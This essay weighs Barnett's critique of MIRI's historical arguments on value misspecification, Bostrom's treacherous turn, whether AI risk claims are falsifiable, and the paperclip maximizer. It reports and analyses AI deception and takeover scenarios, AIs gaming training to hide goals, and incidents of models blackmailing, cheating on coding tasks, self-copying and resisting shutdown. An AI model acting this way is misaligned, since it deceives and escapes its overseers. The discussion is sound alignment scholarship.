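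Among Yudkowsky's surviving texts, "Magical Categories" (2008) is stronger evidence for Barnett than most of what Barnett quotes. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that novices think Friendly AI, his name then for safe AI, is about coercing a machine that wants something else. He told them that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", of conveying the boundaries of a category like "good", which no training data given to the AI early on can fully define. When someone raised the essay in an earlier LessWrong argument, a defender of Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that an AI would know what humans want and not care, admitted that these quotations were better than the ones he had seen so far. He thought that opinion might have shifted somewhat between 2008 and 2013.

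Soares checked his paper and found a line in the abstract about machines that understand what is intended but don't do it. He took this as a sign that he remembered correctly. When Barnett explained that he hadn't accused Soares of saying otherwise either, Soares thanked him and apologized for making him repeat himself. The abstract confirms what Soares remembered about understanding, which nobody had disputed, but it doesn't address his remark about extracting preferences.

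Soares said he only partly saw why it mattered that GPT-4 can answer ethical questions. He didn't think its answers were in the right form to connect to a superintelligent optimizer. Barnett asked him to name a task in this area that people can do but models won't be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from 1990 and earlier, then asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to produce anything like coherent extrapolated volition, though he admitted that this was only an indirect test of the relevant ability.

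John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who often defends a similar view, tried to restate the MIRI position. He argued that what people say when asked about morality isn't the same as what they value, and that a powerful AI that optimized for approving answers would kill everyone. He thought Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger would have accepted this summary in 2016 as readily as they would now. But he said that none of them, himself included, had ever explained these ideas particularly clearly, and that most of the historical arguments were attempts to force the ideas into "leaky analogies". If he is right, readers who took the analogies at face value can't have been very careless.

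Bensinger gave the best reason for thinking that caring is much harder to instil than understanding. He argued that reality "bites back" at false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about people will probably reason badly about chemistry too, and its mistakes will show, whereas an AI that doesn't value human welfare can be just as good at chemistry. One commenter replied that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalize bad preferences as well. Bensinger answered with the example of an AI whose makers want it to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose the AI would rather calculate digits of pi, but believes that producing diamonds for now gives it the best chance of doing that later. It will do as well in training as an AI that loves diamonds, so its makers can't use training to select one over the other.

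After Barnett explained that he meant an explicit function that anyone could consult, Bensinger said he saw how this differed from an AI being good with language. But he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett replied by citing the Arbital page, according to which finding such a function "probably solves the whole problem". Bensinger's denial may be an honest account of what people at MIRI thought, but it contradicts the page.

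MIRI's defenders disagreed about what the old standard had been. One said that good human judgement was never going to be enough, and that coherent extrapolated volition had been about this. Bensinger disagreed. He would be satisfied with an AI that built some useful equipment under human control and then shut itself down, and he thought it wouldn't need to solve any problems in moral philosophy. Another reader saw the demand for superhuman judgement as a motte-and-bailey, a switch between a bold claim and a safer one. Yudkowsky's story about the burning building seems to require no more moral insight than any firefighter has.

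### "Understanding a sentence in English"

One of Yudkowsky's critics in the thread claimed that Yudkowsky had very clearly thought a major part of the problem was that AIs wouldn't grasp human concepts until they were superintelligent, or very nearly so. When someone asked for a source, Barnett offered a comment from 2010.

In the comment, Yudkowsky quotes another LessWrong user's sentence, "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and adds, "Well said. I shall have to try to remember that tagline." The user was arguing with someone who found it incredible that an AI might take over the world. He compared this person to a sceptic of sixty years earlier who could imagine a computer playing a legal game of chess but not beating several grandmasters at once. Getting from legal chess to beating grandmasters had taken only a few decades, and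 he doubted that getting from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long.

The remark Yudkowsky approved of is about how quickly one ability would follow another, and it doesn't mention alignment. It also isn't clear that it was a bad prediction. Another commenter pointed out that a few decades haven't passed since computers learned to understand English.

Barnett said that the comment gave the claim "some support" and was at the very least consistent with it. Bensinger replied that every off-topic remark Yudkowsky has ever made is consistent with the claim, and that expecting language ability to come late isn't the same as thinking it would solve a major part of alignment. He complained that Barnett was "happily running with extremely tenuous evidence" for one view while dismissing evidence from the time against it. He said Barnett also seemed unconcerned that Yudkowsky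 and Soares kept telling him he had misread them, or that they would have had to hold this belief secretly for many years. Bensinger, who had worked with them for ten years, vouched for their account.

Bensinger is right that the comment is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky thought about alignment. He also had better evidence from the time. By his account, MIRI took care to say in its first technical agenda, in 2014, that the problem wasn't AI being bad with language. He argued that if anyone at MIRI had thought it was, it should be easy to find an example of them saying so in twenty years. But this argument fails against Barnett's main claim, because Barnett can quote people at MIRI saying that specification is hard. Bensinger's testimony doesn't settle the matter either. He was one of the three people Barnett was criticizing, and he can vouch for what his colleagues thought, while Barnett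 was mostly asking what they had published.

A more sensible use of the 2010 remark is in a footnote to *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, where Barnett places it beside Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to be so good with language so early. Barnett guesses that specifying goals looked hard partly because MIRI's writers expected language understanding to arrive just before AGI, too late to be used. Someone who expected that would naturally write about programmers trying to put human wishes into code. Bensinger agrees that the machine in the 2007 essay is bad with language, but says the argument doesn't depend on that. Even if the machine were connected to a good conversationalist, he says, someone would still have to get the right content into its goals.

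The point at which an AI learns human concepts can matter to MIRI's argument even if the conclusion stays the same. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a later essay, argues that today's AIs train on so much human writing that they must learn very early what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty". The essay also grants that an AI can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, and cites Bensinger's genie. But if an AI learns these concepts early, its developers can still retrain it and can refer to the concepts when they do. In MIRI's older picture, developers had almost no opportunity to do this.

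Bensinger asked for concrete ways in which good language skills would help people control a superintelligence. Somebody suggested making AI systems think aloud in English so that a person can follow their reasoning. Bensinger didn't dismiss the idea, and noted that MIRI had shown interest in such work with its Visible Thoughts Project, but he denied that it was a breakthrough. Yudkowsky saw a small reason for optimism in the possibility that language models would become central to AI, because English sentences might then play an essential part in an AI's thinking. He saw a much bigger reason for pessimism in the success of deep learning, because its workings are so opaque.

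### Loosemore and Hibbard

Some of the best evidence of how people read MIRI at the time comes from critics who thought its scenarios absurd. In the mid-2010s the AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacked the story of an AI that puts everyone on a dopamine drip after its programmers tell it to make people happy. He argued that this AI would know that its programmers did not want this, and that only a flaw in its own design had led it to the plan. To go ahead anyway, it would have to assume that its own reasoning could not be wrong, which Loosemore called the doctrine of logical infallibility. He thought that a machine so ready to trust a faulty conclusion would make too many other mistakes ever to become superintelligent.

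Loosemore took MIRI's side to be saying that the AI would understand and do it anyway. He thought this idea incoherent, so he wasn't attributing it to MIRI to make them look good, and no language model yet existed that could have given anyone a motive to reinterpret MIRI's position. His reading is therefore strong evidence that the claim "it will know but not care" predates 2023. He also assumed that the trouble began with a flawed goal, which the AI then followed too faithfully. Barnett reads Bensinger's genie the same way.

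An older exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard bears more directly on specification. Hibbard had proposed building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then wiring the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence built this way would fill the cosmos with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognize human expressions better than a person does, and tiny pictures certainly wouldn't fool it. In his 2011 paper "Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard found it self-evident that no superintelligence would be so stupid, but that calling the AI stupid only expresses dislike of what it does.

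Hibbard's proposal has the same structure as the plan that Barnett accepted from Kokotajlo, with a recognizer of happy people in place of a language model. Both would train one system to tell good outcomes from bad ones, then use its verdicts as the goal of a more powerful system. Yudkowsky expected this to fail partly because the learned function would give its highest score to something that nobody wanted. That is a claim about the quality of the function, and GPT-4 is some evidence against it, since it would not mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy person. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people ask GPT-4 about fairly ordinary outcomes, while Yudkowsky was worried about the outcome that a superintelligence would find if it searched for the highest score.

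Bensinger's 2013 essay was a general answer to readers who thought that a clever AI would surely do what people meant. MIRI's writers were already telling such readers in 2011 and 2013 what they say now, so they can hardly be accused of moving the goalposts on whether AI would understand people. But their answers relied on how hard it is to write the goal correctly, and Barnett says they have since played down that part of the old argument.

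### Barnett's account of his own essay

Barnett reviewed his essay a year later and admitted to careless wording, but he had not changed his mind about its content. He agreed with another reviewer that the essay was important but not well executed. He also thought he had been wrong to frame it as a reply to MIRI's description of the problem.

Barnett's restatement disputes the belief, common around 2015 by his account, that an AI would follow a subtly wrong goal exactly. His original essay was about what three named people had said about value functions. The new version is easier to defend because Bensinger's testimony can't show what a whole community commonly believed. Barnett warned readers that the two versions differed. Without that warning, his critics could have accused him of changing his claim.

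Barnett had also revised the essay while people were arguing about it. One reader, trying to work out why so many had misunderstood him, pointed to the paragraph that distinguishes an AI's private understanding of values from a function that people can consult, and admitted that he had lost focus while reading it. Barnett said that he had added that paragraph later, but that the version Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered contained another paragraph that made essentially the same point.

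The note at the top of Barnett's essay recommends a summary by a reader called Linch, who imagines a hundred-line computer program that perfectly specifies human values. Linch writes that anyone who learned of such a program should conclude that values aren't very complex after all, and that GPT-4 is a looser version of the same discovery. But Barnett later explained that the simplicity of human values hadn't been a large part of his essay, and that he had meant to emphasize that developers now have an explicit representation of those values that they can use in training.

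Barnett plainly disclaimed a view in his essay and was available to answer questions, but the three people he was writing about still attributed that view to him. This makes it easier to believe Yudkowsky when he says that people have misread him. Barnett had better evidence, because he could point to sentences that were already in the essay when the three replied to it. Yudkowsky can point to similar evidence about whether an AI will understand people, but not for his claim that MIRI never meant anything except preferences.

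Barnett asks readers to read his essay carefully and check the footnotes before they object, which is fair. He relies on "a straightforward reading" of Soares's talk, and Soares might say the talk deserves more than that. But critics of MIRI have to work with the texts available. Barnett and colleagues complained in 2025 that they had no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. In 2023 Barnett had to piece together MIRI's position from talks, short reference pages and one approving remark about someone else's sentence. Some of these sources support his reading much better than others.

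## Whether the old warnings covered only AIs far stronger than today's

Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* is about whether language models can say what people value. He has also made a simpler argument, based on the fact that the models generally do what their users intend. After GPT-4 came out, he complained online that people kept answering this argument with the old objection that an AI can understand what people value without caring about it, although he was talking about behaviour.

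One defender of the older writers agreed that Barnett's critics had misunderstood him, but said that Barnett had misunderstood a different point. The defender wrote that "we" had always believed an AI would be easy to direct while it was too weak to seize power. On this reading, a well-behaved chatbot doesn't count against the warnings, because they were about much stronger machines. The defender's evidence was a few pages of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

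### The treacherous turn

In those pages Bostrom imagines AI spreading over some decades into trains, cars, household robots and weapons. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, so engineers make them smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer, and they have good statistics to support this. Then a team builds a seed AI and tests it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, where its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. Anyone who still objects has to explain why the earlier alarms were false. Large industries want the project to succeed, and the team goes ahead.

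Bostrom argues that the trend could reverse: "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates more as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning, takes unrivaled power, and starts remaking the world to suit its final goals.

Bostrom tells readers not to limit the idea of such a turn to the obvious explanation that the AI was only pretending. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its programmers to build a successor with much the same goals. It might break down in an interesting way that taught them a false lesson and made them trust the next system too much.

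Bostrom also describes an AI that begins with no plan to deceive anybody. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by pleasing him in ordinary ways, with helpful answers, a delightful personality and plenty of money. It gets better at all of these until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain would make him happier still. It has nothing to hide until it realises this, and may then conceal its plan until nobody can stop it.

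The defender's interpretation fits this passage well. Bostrom describes a long run of reassuring evidence and says it wouldn't show that the AI was safe, so a reader in 2014 had no reason to think a polite chatbot would refute him. But the defender overstates the case by saying that Bostrom "predicted" AIs would become easier to direct until the turn. Bostrom offers a scenario and says things "could" go this way, so he deserves credit for allowing for good behaviour in advance but not for forecasting it.

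### Whether GPT-4 is biding its time

Barnett replied that the passage could be used to defend the old warnings only if language models were behaving well as part of a plan to take over later, and he didn't think they were. GPT-4 could explain what an off switch was and what would happen if somebody used it, but it showed no sign of wanting to prevent this. He added that the reassuring trend Bostrom described came from narrow machines, while language models are general. Barnett would never have based his argument on self-driving cars in 2019.

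He is only partly right about the text. The cars and drones in the story are narrow AIs, but the seed AI in the sandbox is meant to be general, and its good behaviour is the last and most persuasive source of false reassurance.

The defender reread the pages and conceded that pretence was Bostrom's central example, then turned to the sponsor. The defender suggested that GPT-4 might sincerely try to help but have values slightly different from ours. If somebody made it much more intelligent without changing those values, it would eventually notice the difference and begin to plot. The defender wasn't confident of this and admitted that GPT-4's values might be good enough. The defender also didn't expect events to follow this course exactly, since developers will probably train new models from scratch and change the values as they go.

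This is a fair use of Bostrom, and it explains why an honest chatbot can't settle the matter. It also partly supports Barnett. If the first fairly general AIs are not pretending, the book's main example doesn't describe them, and Barnett said this was enough to update significantly towards thinking alignment is easier. He didn't claim that anyone had solved the problem for AIs of unlimited intelligence.

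The defender also argued that language models are barely agentic, meaning very bad at pursuing a goal on their own over a long period, and so "just aren't the kind of system" that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been warning about. Barnett agreed about the models but distrusted the argument, because people can say this about any AI that turns out to be safe. He also thought the distinction might not matter, because developers could build a corrigible AI, one that lets people switch it off or change it, instead of the dangerous kind if they can make one that does the job as well. The defender answered that nobody knows how to keep a much more agentic AI corrigible, and doubted that prompts and imperfect training would be enough.

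Barnett and the defender agreed on why it was good news that AIs were gaining general knowledge before agency. The defender described an older vision in which developers would train an agent on video games and simulated worlds, and only later teach it about ours. By the time such an agent seemed friendly, it might already be pretending in order to gain power. Instead, general knowledge arrived first and agency is coming later, which gives researchers time to study how models work and to use weaker AIs to police stronger ones. The defender had become more hopeful about the technical problem but still put the chance of doom above 50%, largely because there seemed to be less time left and less prospect of coordination. Barnett was substantially more optimistic about coordination. The two also still disagreed about whether Yudkowsky or Bostrom had strongly predicted that agency would come first,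 which the defender denied.

### The robot and the vase

Barnett's best example of a warning that isn't limited to AIs far stronger than today's is a 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, "Learning Preferences by Looking at the World". They discuss a household robot that breaks things while it cleans because the people who wrote its reward function forgot to include some of the things they wanted left alone. Shah and Krasheninnikov expressly set aside the separate problem of robots failing in unfamiliar conditions, and say the simple reward would encourage the damage even without that problem.

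Barnett imagines a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleans a room properly, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral rules and lets its owner switch it off. He says its builder would have solved a substantial part of what the post called the problem. He expects many people on LessWrong to reply that they had always thought getting this far would be easy with a robot no smarter than a person. He asks why, if that is true, almost nobody said so at the time.

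Some people had distinguished weaker AIs from superintelligence earlier than Barnett thought. One reader produced an old comment on another researcher's method for keeping robots from breaking vases. The comment said the method might help with housecleaning robots but would probably stop helping somewhere between them and superintelligence. Barnett interpreted this as a demand for methods that keep working as AIs get smarter, and argued that a robot that truly followed moral rules would probably rely on such a method. That may be so, but the comment still makes the distinction. The reader also pointed to a list of the main sources of AI risk, where in 2019 this problem was part of one entry out of thirty, which Barnett noticed was the third.

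Better evidence comes from the responses to a plan by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who proposed starting with a weak aligned AI and using it to build stronger ones. A participant in the early 2016 discussion recalls that most commenters were willing to grant Christiano the weak aligned AI and attacked the later steps. When Yudkowsky criticized the plan in 2018, he also focused on whether alignment would survive as the AI's abilities grew. These responses came before today's chatbots, so they couldn't have been attempts to explain those chatbots away. But people can grant a premise for the sake of argument, so the responses don't show that the critics thought a weak aligned AI would be easy to make.

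Shah concedes in his own answer that when he joined the field in late 2017, he thought the problem was to construct a utility function for an AI to optimize, which he now calls clearly wrong, and that he probably kept worrying about this sort of thing until around mid-2019. He also advises against relying too much on conference papers or posts for machine learning researchers, because peer reviewers would object if anyone gave the real reasons for the work. He has a point, but readers who followed this advice would have to trust what he says about his motives over what he published.

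Another researcher, who had written about alignment since 2014, said the old posts repeatedly predicted that AIs would be good at judging what people approve of long before they became dangerous. The researcher had mainly feared treacherous turns and plans too clever for people to evaluate. The researcher admitted overestimating how much developers would soon rely on training AIs by trial and error over long tasks, and invited readers to look for damaging quotations.

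This researcher was more critical of Yudkowsky, who apparently "didn't even expect AI systems to be able to talk" before they showed potentially catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, Yudkowsky's older writing implied a rough threshold below the level of a fluent chatbot. If he now said that the danger begins far above GPT-4, he might be correct, but he would be raising that threshold. Bostrom's pages imply no such threshold. The claim that the old warnings covered only much stronger AIs is therefore true of Bostrom, doubtful for Yudkowsky and false of the post about the robot.

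### What would count against it

Imagine an engineer who warns a village that its bridge will collapse under heavy traffic but never says how heavy. Carts cross it for years, and then cars do. Whenever someone teases her about it, she says she meant something heavier. She may be right about what she meant and about the bridge. But a farmer with a loaded lorry can't learn from her whether it's safe to cross, and no crossing so far could have proved her wrong.

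In 2024, while arguing with Yudkowsky about the 2007 essay, Barnett asked him how capable an AI would have to be for the trouble to begin. Barnett thought the charitable interpretation was that Yudkowsky had always expected it to begin at a level very far above GPT-4. He wrote that the essay's wording made this interpretation plausible, and that it could save the theory from refutation. He then proposed two observations and asked whether either would contradict the theory.

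The first is an AI about as capable as a person in the top 1% at long tasks on a computer. It can learn to play Minecraft well after a few hours of play, hold a variety of remote jobs and pursue a goal coherently over several months. It generally follows instructions as people intended them, and it lets people shut it off or change it however they like.

In the second, AIs do much of the work in the economy, including scientific research. They speed up technology so much that shops sell strawberries that are identical cell by cell, though not molecule by molecule, and everyone is still alive. The strawberries are a joking reference to Yudkowsky, who has long used making two such strawberries as his example of a task that would take a dangerously powerful AI.

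People could make the first observation before any disaster, but Bostrom's deceiver would also let people switch it off while it was weak. The observation is much stronger evidence if researchers can also examine the AI's reasoning and find no plot there. The second observation is harder to explain away, since AIs that could do all that research would presumably have had many chances to strike. But people could make it only after running the risk that the theory describes.

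The defender of Bostrom had come closer to stating a level of capability. On this view, AIs will stay fairly corrigible until about the time they match people at acting on their own over long periods, whether that is next year or in 2030. Barnett's first AI would count against this view, which rules out such an AI, or at least makes it unlikely. But the defender suspected that he and Barnett would make the same predictions until some point of no return, leaving them nothing to bet on.

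Barnett asked how sharp the change would be. He described a future where AIs gradually become more agentic but stay obedient for three years, then reach human level in the fourth and overthrow everyone. In his own version, there is no sharp change, and AIs stay obedient even after they have clearly surpassed humans. The defender called this a good question and had no ready answer, but agreed that a long period of moderately agentic AIs would require people to say what they expected to see during it.

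Another participant in the discussion took a stricter view. They argued that the reasons for an AI to scheme already exist, but present models can't plan well enough to act on them, so their behaviour isn't evidence either way.

Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If weak AIs are certain to behave well in both cases, she learns nothing from their good behaviour and stays at 50%. But suppose they have a 99% chance of behaving well if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Good behaviour then raises her estimate that alignment is easy to about 52%. Bad behaviour, which is ten times as likely if alignment is hard, raises her estimate that it is hard to about 91%. The numbers are invented, but they show that she can consistently learn a lot from misbehaviour and only a little from its absence, though she can't claim that weak AIs' behaviour is no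 evidence and then cite their misbehaviour as evidence.

### The gap in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares centre *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a threshold. In the passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the greatest difficulty is "the gap between before and after". Before the threshold, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. Afterwards it could do both, so whatever keeps it from trying must already be in place. Engineers can test their ideas only before the threshold, but the ideas must work on the first try once an AI has crossed it.

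The book defines the point where the danger begins by what the AI could do to us, which nobody can determine from a test score. Yudkowsky and Soares openly acknowledge that testing is difficult, and they make that difficulty part of their case for alarm.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. They note that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range, where people can notice problems and correct them. OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching what went wrong. The book's online supplement compares slow progress to raising captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. Their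 argument is good against a sudden change in ability but weaker against Bostrom's sponsor example. In that example, the AI improves gradually and gives its makers nothing to patch until it thinks of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

They mainly object that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. His generosity so far doesn't rule this out, but it would be silly to believe it without specific evidence. They also say, however, that the theory would most naturally predict that we'd catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that we rarely if ever do. The absence of such plots counts against the theory only if the theory does predict them, and in that case it is testable.

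One commenter objected that logical arguments count as evidence too. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers that current models can't yet carry out, the commenter argued, that is reason enough to worry about later models. The commenter added that when researchers do get a model to behave this way, people dismiss the experiment as a toy.

Yudkowsky and Soares already cite the behavior of today's AIs as support. Their online supplement lists incidents that, they say, look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these incidents are rare and that the behavior is all too human, since Hitler was a person. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares call a chatbot's friendliness a noisy source of evidence, because its developers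 kept training it until it said friendly things.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic when he reviewed the book's central argument, thinks people worried about alignment often "try to have the evidence both ways". He says they can use the bad incidents merely to illustrate a view they hold on other grounds, but if they learn from the bad cases, they should learn from the good ones too.

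Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial defence, since misbehaviour that survives training against it is more informative than good behaviour that training rewards. Carlsmith replies that models also behave fairly well in situations somewhat unlike those in their training, so they aren't just repeating what was rewarded. He still finds it plausible that the models' motives are strange, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm about depending on such motives in AIs smarter than people. He hopes AIs can do a great deal of useful safety research before alignment becomes radically harder, if it does.

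The same standard applies to Barnett, who had said that the shutdown problem was pretty clearly on its way to being solved, at least for AIs with some awareness of their situation. Carlsmith reports that models have since been willing to deceive people, copy themselves to other machines and resist shutdown, mostly for reasons a person could recognize, such as finishing a task. These incidents are evidence against Barnett's claim about shutdown, though they don't show that a treacherous turn is coming. He should count them as readily as he counts GPT-4's good behaviour.

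## What the paperclip maximizer was meant to show

The best-known story about dangerous AI ends with the Earth turned into paperclips, and people tell it in two ways. In the popular version, a company tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as it can, and the AI takes apart the factory, the town and finally the people to use their atoms. In the other version, researchers try to train an AI to do something sensible, such as following orders safely, but it ends up valuing some pattern of matter that means nothing to anybody and might happen to look like a paperclip.

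Yudkowsky says the popular version of the paperclip maximizer is a mistake. He describes the "original usage and intended meaning" as a warning against handing the future to just any superintelligence, because what it values most might be worth very little to us, however broad-minded we are. He says the "misunderstood and widespread meaning" is that the first AGI might appear in a paperclip factory and mechanically carry out its orders, so that people get what they had in mind "but too much of it".

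It matters which version Yudkowsky meant, because the behavior of chatbots mainly counts against the popular one, in which an AI told to make paperclips does so even if it kills people. If a stationery company asks GPT-4 how to make more paperclips, GPT-4 will suggest cheaper wire or a second shift, and it won't suggest harming anyone. That is much weaker evidence about whether a far stronger AI would come out of training with some strange goal of its own. A critic may therefore suspect that Yudkowsky dropped the popular version once it began to look bad.

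### The wording in 2003 and 2004

The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would transform human life. He wrote that the hostile AIs he worried about would have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that our judgment that this is "stupid" depends on "our full moral architectures".

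Yudkowsky says that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue something we find idiotic, since a mind without our values wouldn't find it idiotic. Writers on AI risk now call this the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky doesn't say how an AI would come to be devoted to paperclips. Its owner might have ordered it to make them, or its training might have gone wrong. The word "manufacturing" in his passing remark slightly suggests ordinary paperclips rather than molecular ones.

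According to a LessWrong user who had the AI model Claude search the old archives, Yudkowsky also cited AIXI-tl in the same thread as an example of something superhumanly effective, hostile and not sentient. AIXI-tl, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, within fixed limits on computing time and program length. It has no way to acquire a different goal, so it is a poor illustration of inner misalignment.

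Bostrom mentions paperclips twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses them to explain that AIs needn't have human motives. A superintelligence could have as its only goal "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Yudkowsky had made the same point on the mailing list. Bostrom later explains how this might happen. A well-meaning team of programmers might "make a big mistake in designing" the AI's goal system, and the AI would start turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

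People usually call this second passage an example of outer alignment failure, which seems right, because the programmers design the goal and get it wrong. But nobody in it orders paperclips. The programmers mean well, and presumably want something like the friendly superintelligence that Bostrom recommends. He even suggests that people could ask a superintelligence to work out "the real intention of our request", so that a badly worded request needn't lead to disaster. That doesn't fit well with the popular version, in which an AI ruins the world by taking an order too literally. However, he ends the paragraph about the programmers by telling readers to be careful what they wish for, and the popular version could plausibly have grown out of that warning.

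*Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a message Yudkowsky (2004) sent to SL4, a mailing list he had founded, is the best evidence of how he pictured the paperclip maximizer. He and Keith Henson were arguing over whether an AI spread across distant galaxies would come into conflict with itself. Yudkowsky thought that an AI turning everything into paperclips wouldn't, because its target stays constant and "only the aim gets updated". Henson suggested that it might think about what paperclips are for and switch to report covers. Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips.

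Yudkowsky had also guessed that Henson was thinking of something like "reinforcement on neural nets", in which a system's knowledge and its goals aren't cleanly separate. So he seems to have been imagining a different kind of machine, whose goal could be identified separately from its knowledge. Such a goal could still arise by accident. But his present reading involves a neural network that acquires an unintended preference during training, and in 2004 he treated neural networks as Henson's idea. He also told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". This is strange advice if people build such things by accident, though he was probably joking.

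Yudkowsky may still have worried about something like inner alignment before it had that name. A commenter under *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect alignment to fail, imagines him greeting the 2019 paper on the subject as a publishable version of an idea he already knew as "demons". But even if he had that idea well before 2019, he may not have been using paperclips to illustrate it in 2003.

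### Where the factory came from

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes an AI designed to manage production in a factory. Its makers give it the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. He also considers a more modest goal, such as making at least a million paperclips. The AI might still keep going after reaching a million, because it can never be completely certain that it has made that many, and making more would slightly raise the chance that it has.

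This is the popular version, including the factory, which appears in the best-known book on the subject, *Superintelligence*. Its author, Nick Bostrom, is one of the two people who might have thought of the example. The other, Yudkowsky, has called the factory a distortion of the original, which wrongly suggests that careless readers invented it. A technical paper from the years after the book calls the paperclip maximizer "Bostrom's concept" and describes it as a powerful AI "instructed to construct paperclips". The paper cites Yudkowsky in the sentence before, so its writers knew his work.

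Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was using paperclips for other purposes. In Arbital's reference article *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent's utility is the sum of every paperclip's lifetime in seconds, and the agent always takes the action it expects to make that sum largest. The article says that such an agent wouldn't alter its own utility function, since that would lead to fewer paperclips, and that it would seek matter, energy and better technology. It doesn't say where the agent got the function. The version history lists edits by alexei in 2015 and by Yudkowsky from July 2015 to March 2017.

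Yudkowsky used the paperclip maximizer similarly in a list of claims that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny. Caplan (2016) reproduced the list in March and answered it. The list places the paperclip maximizer under instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to acquire resources. The AI doesn't hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could turn into paperclips, and this reasoning holds whether or not anybody ordered the paperclips.

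A companion entry to the Arbital article supports Yudkowsky better. It defines "paperclip" as an arrangement of matter that we would see as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning even if we were prepared to value alien minds and art. This is very close to what he calls the original usage. A reader added that people who say an AI will become a paperclip maximizer don't necessarily mean it will want anything so easy for humans to understand. According to the reader, they mean it will pursue some goal that isn't very near to human preferences, with equally worthless results.

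LessWrong readers had never agreed on what "paperclipper" meant. In the older discussions, one person said it covers any AI that tiles the universe with something. Another complained that two people had just explained the word to him in opposite ways, and asked how close an AI's goals must come to ours before it stops being a paperclipper. A third plainly had the popular version in mind, and wrote about the trouble with giving an AI "a mandate to produce a desirable resource", in this case paperclips.

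### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky corrected the popular version before chatbots became common. According to the archive search, he tweeted in December 2018 that the example was about "utter alignment failure". In his version, a superintelligence ends up with a utility function that looks "randomly-rolled" to us, and tiny molecular structures resembling a paperclip happen to yield the most utility per gram.

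The phrase "per gram" explains why he later preferred to talk about molecular squiggles. Suppose an AI scores one point for every object of a certain shape, and each object uses m grams of matter. With M grams available, it can score M/m points, so it doubles its score by making each object half as heavy. It will keep shrinking them until anything smaller would no longer count. An ordinary paperclip weighs about a gram, so making paperclips would waste nearly all the matter if a single molecule could score the same point.

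Someone arguing for this picture on LessWrong said that a very wide variety of utility functions would lead to lots of small things for this reason. Asked how likely this was, the writer guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. Other superintelligences might make giant mechanical clocks, or have goals more complicated than ours. The writer said they had never considered the question before that day, that the guess might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that nothing else in the argument depended on it.

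Yudkowsky has also described how an AI could end up with such a goal. In his scenario, developers are training a research AI, perhaps just to obey orders safely, and they patch a lot of suggested or attempted misbehaviour. At some point the AI seems to "get it" and starts behaving well, but only because it now understands people well enough to predict what they reward and what they don't want to hear. The developers detect and shut down six goals that would have led it to hide its thinking, but they miss a seventh. Somebody asks to slow down, and somebody else points out that China and Russia have stolen the code. The AI finally remakes the universe to suit a goal that grew out of something like a counter of reward signals on a computer chip. The best arrangement of matter for that goal might be a molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip.

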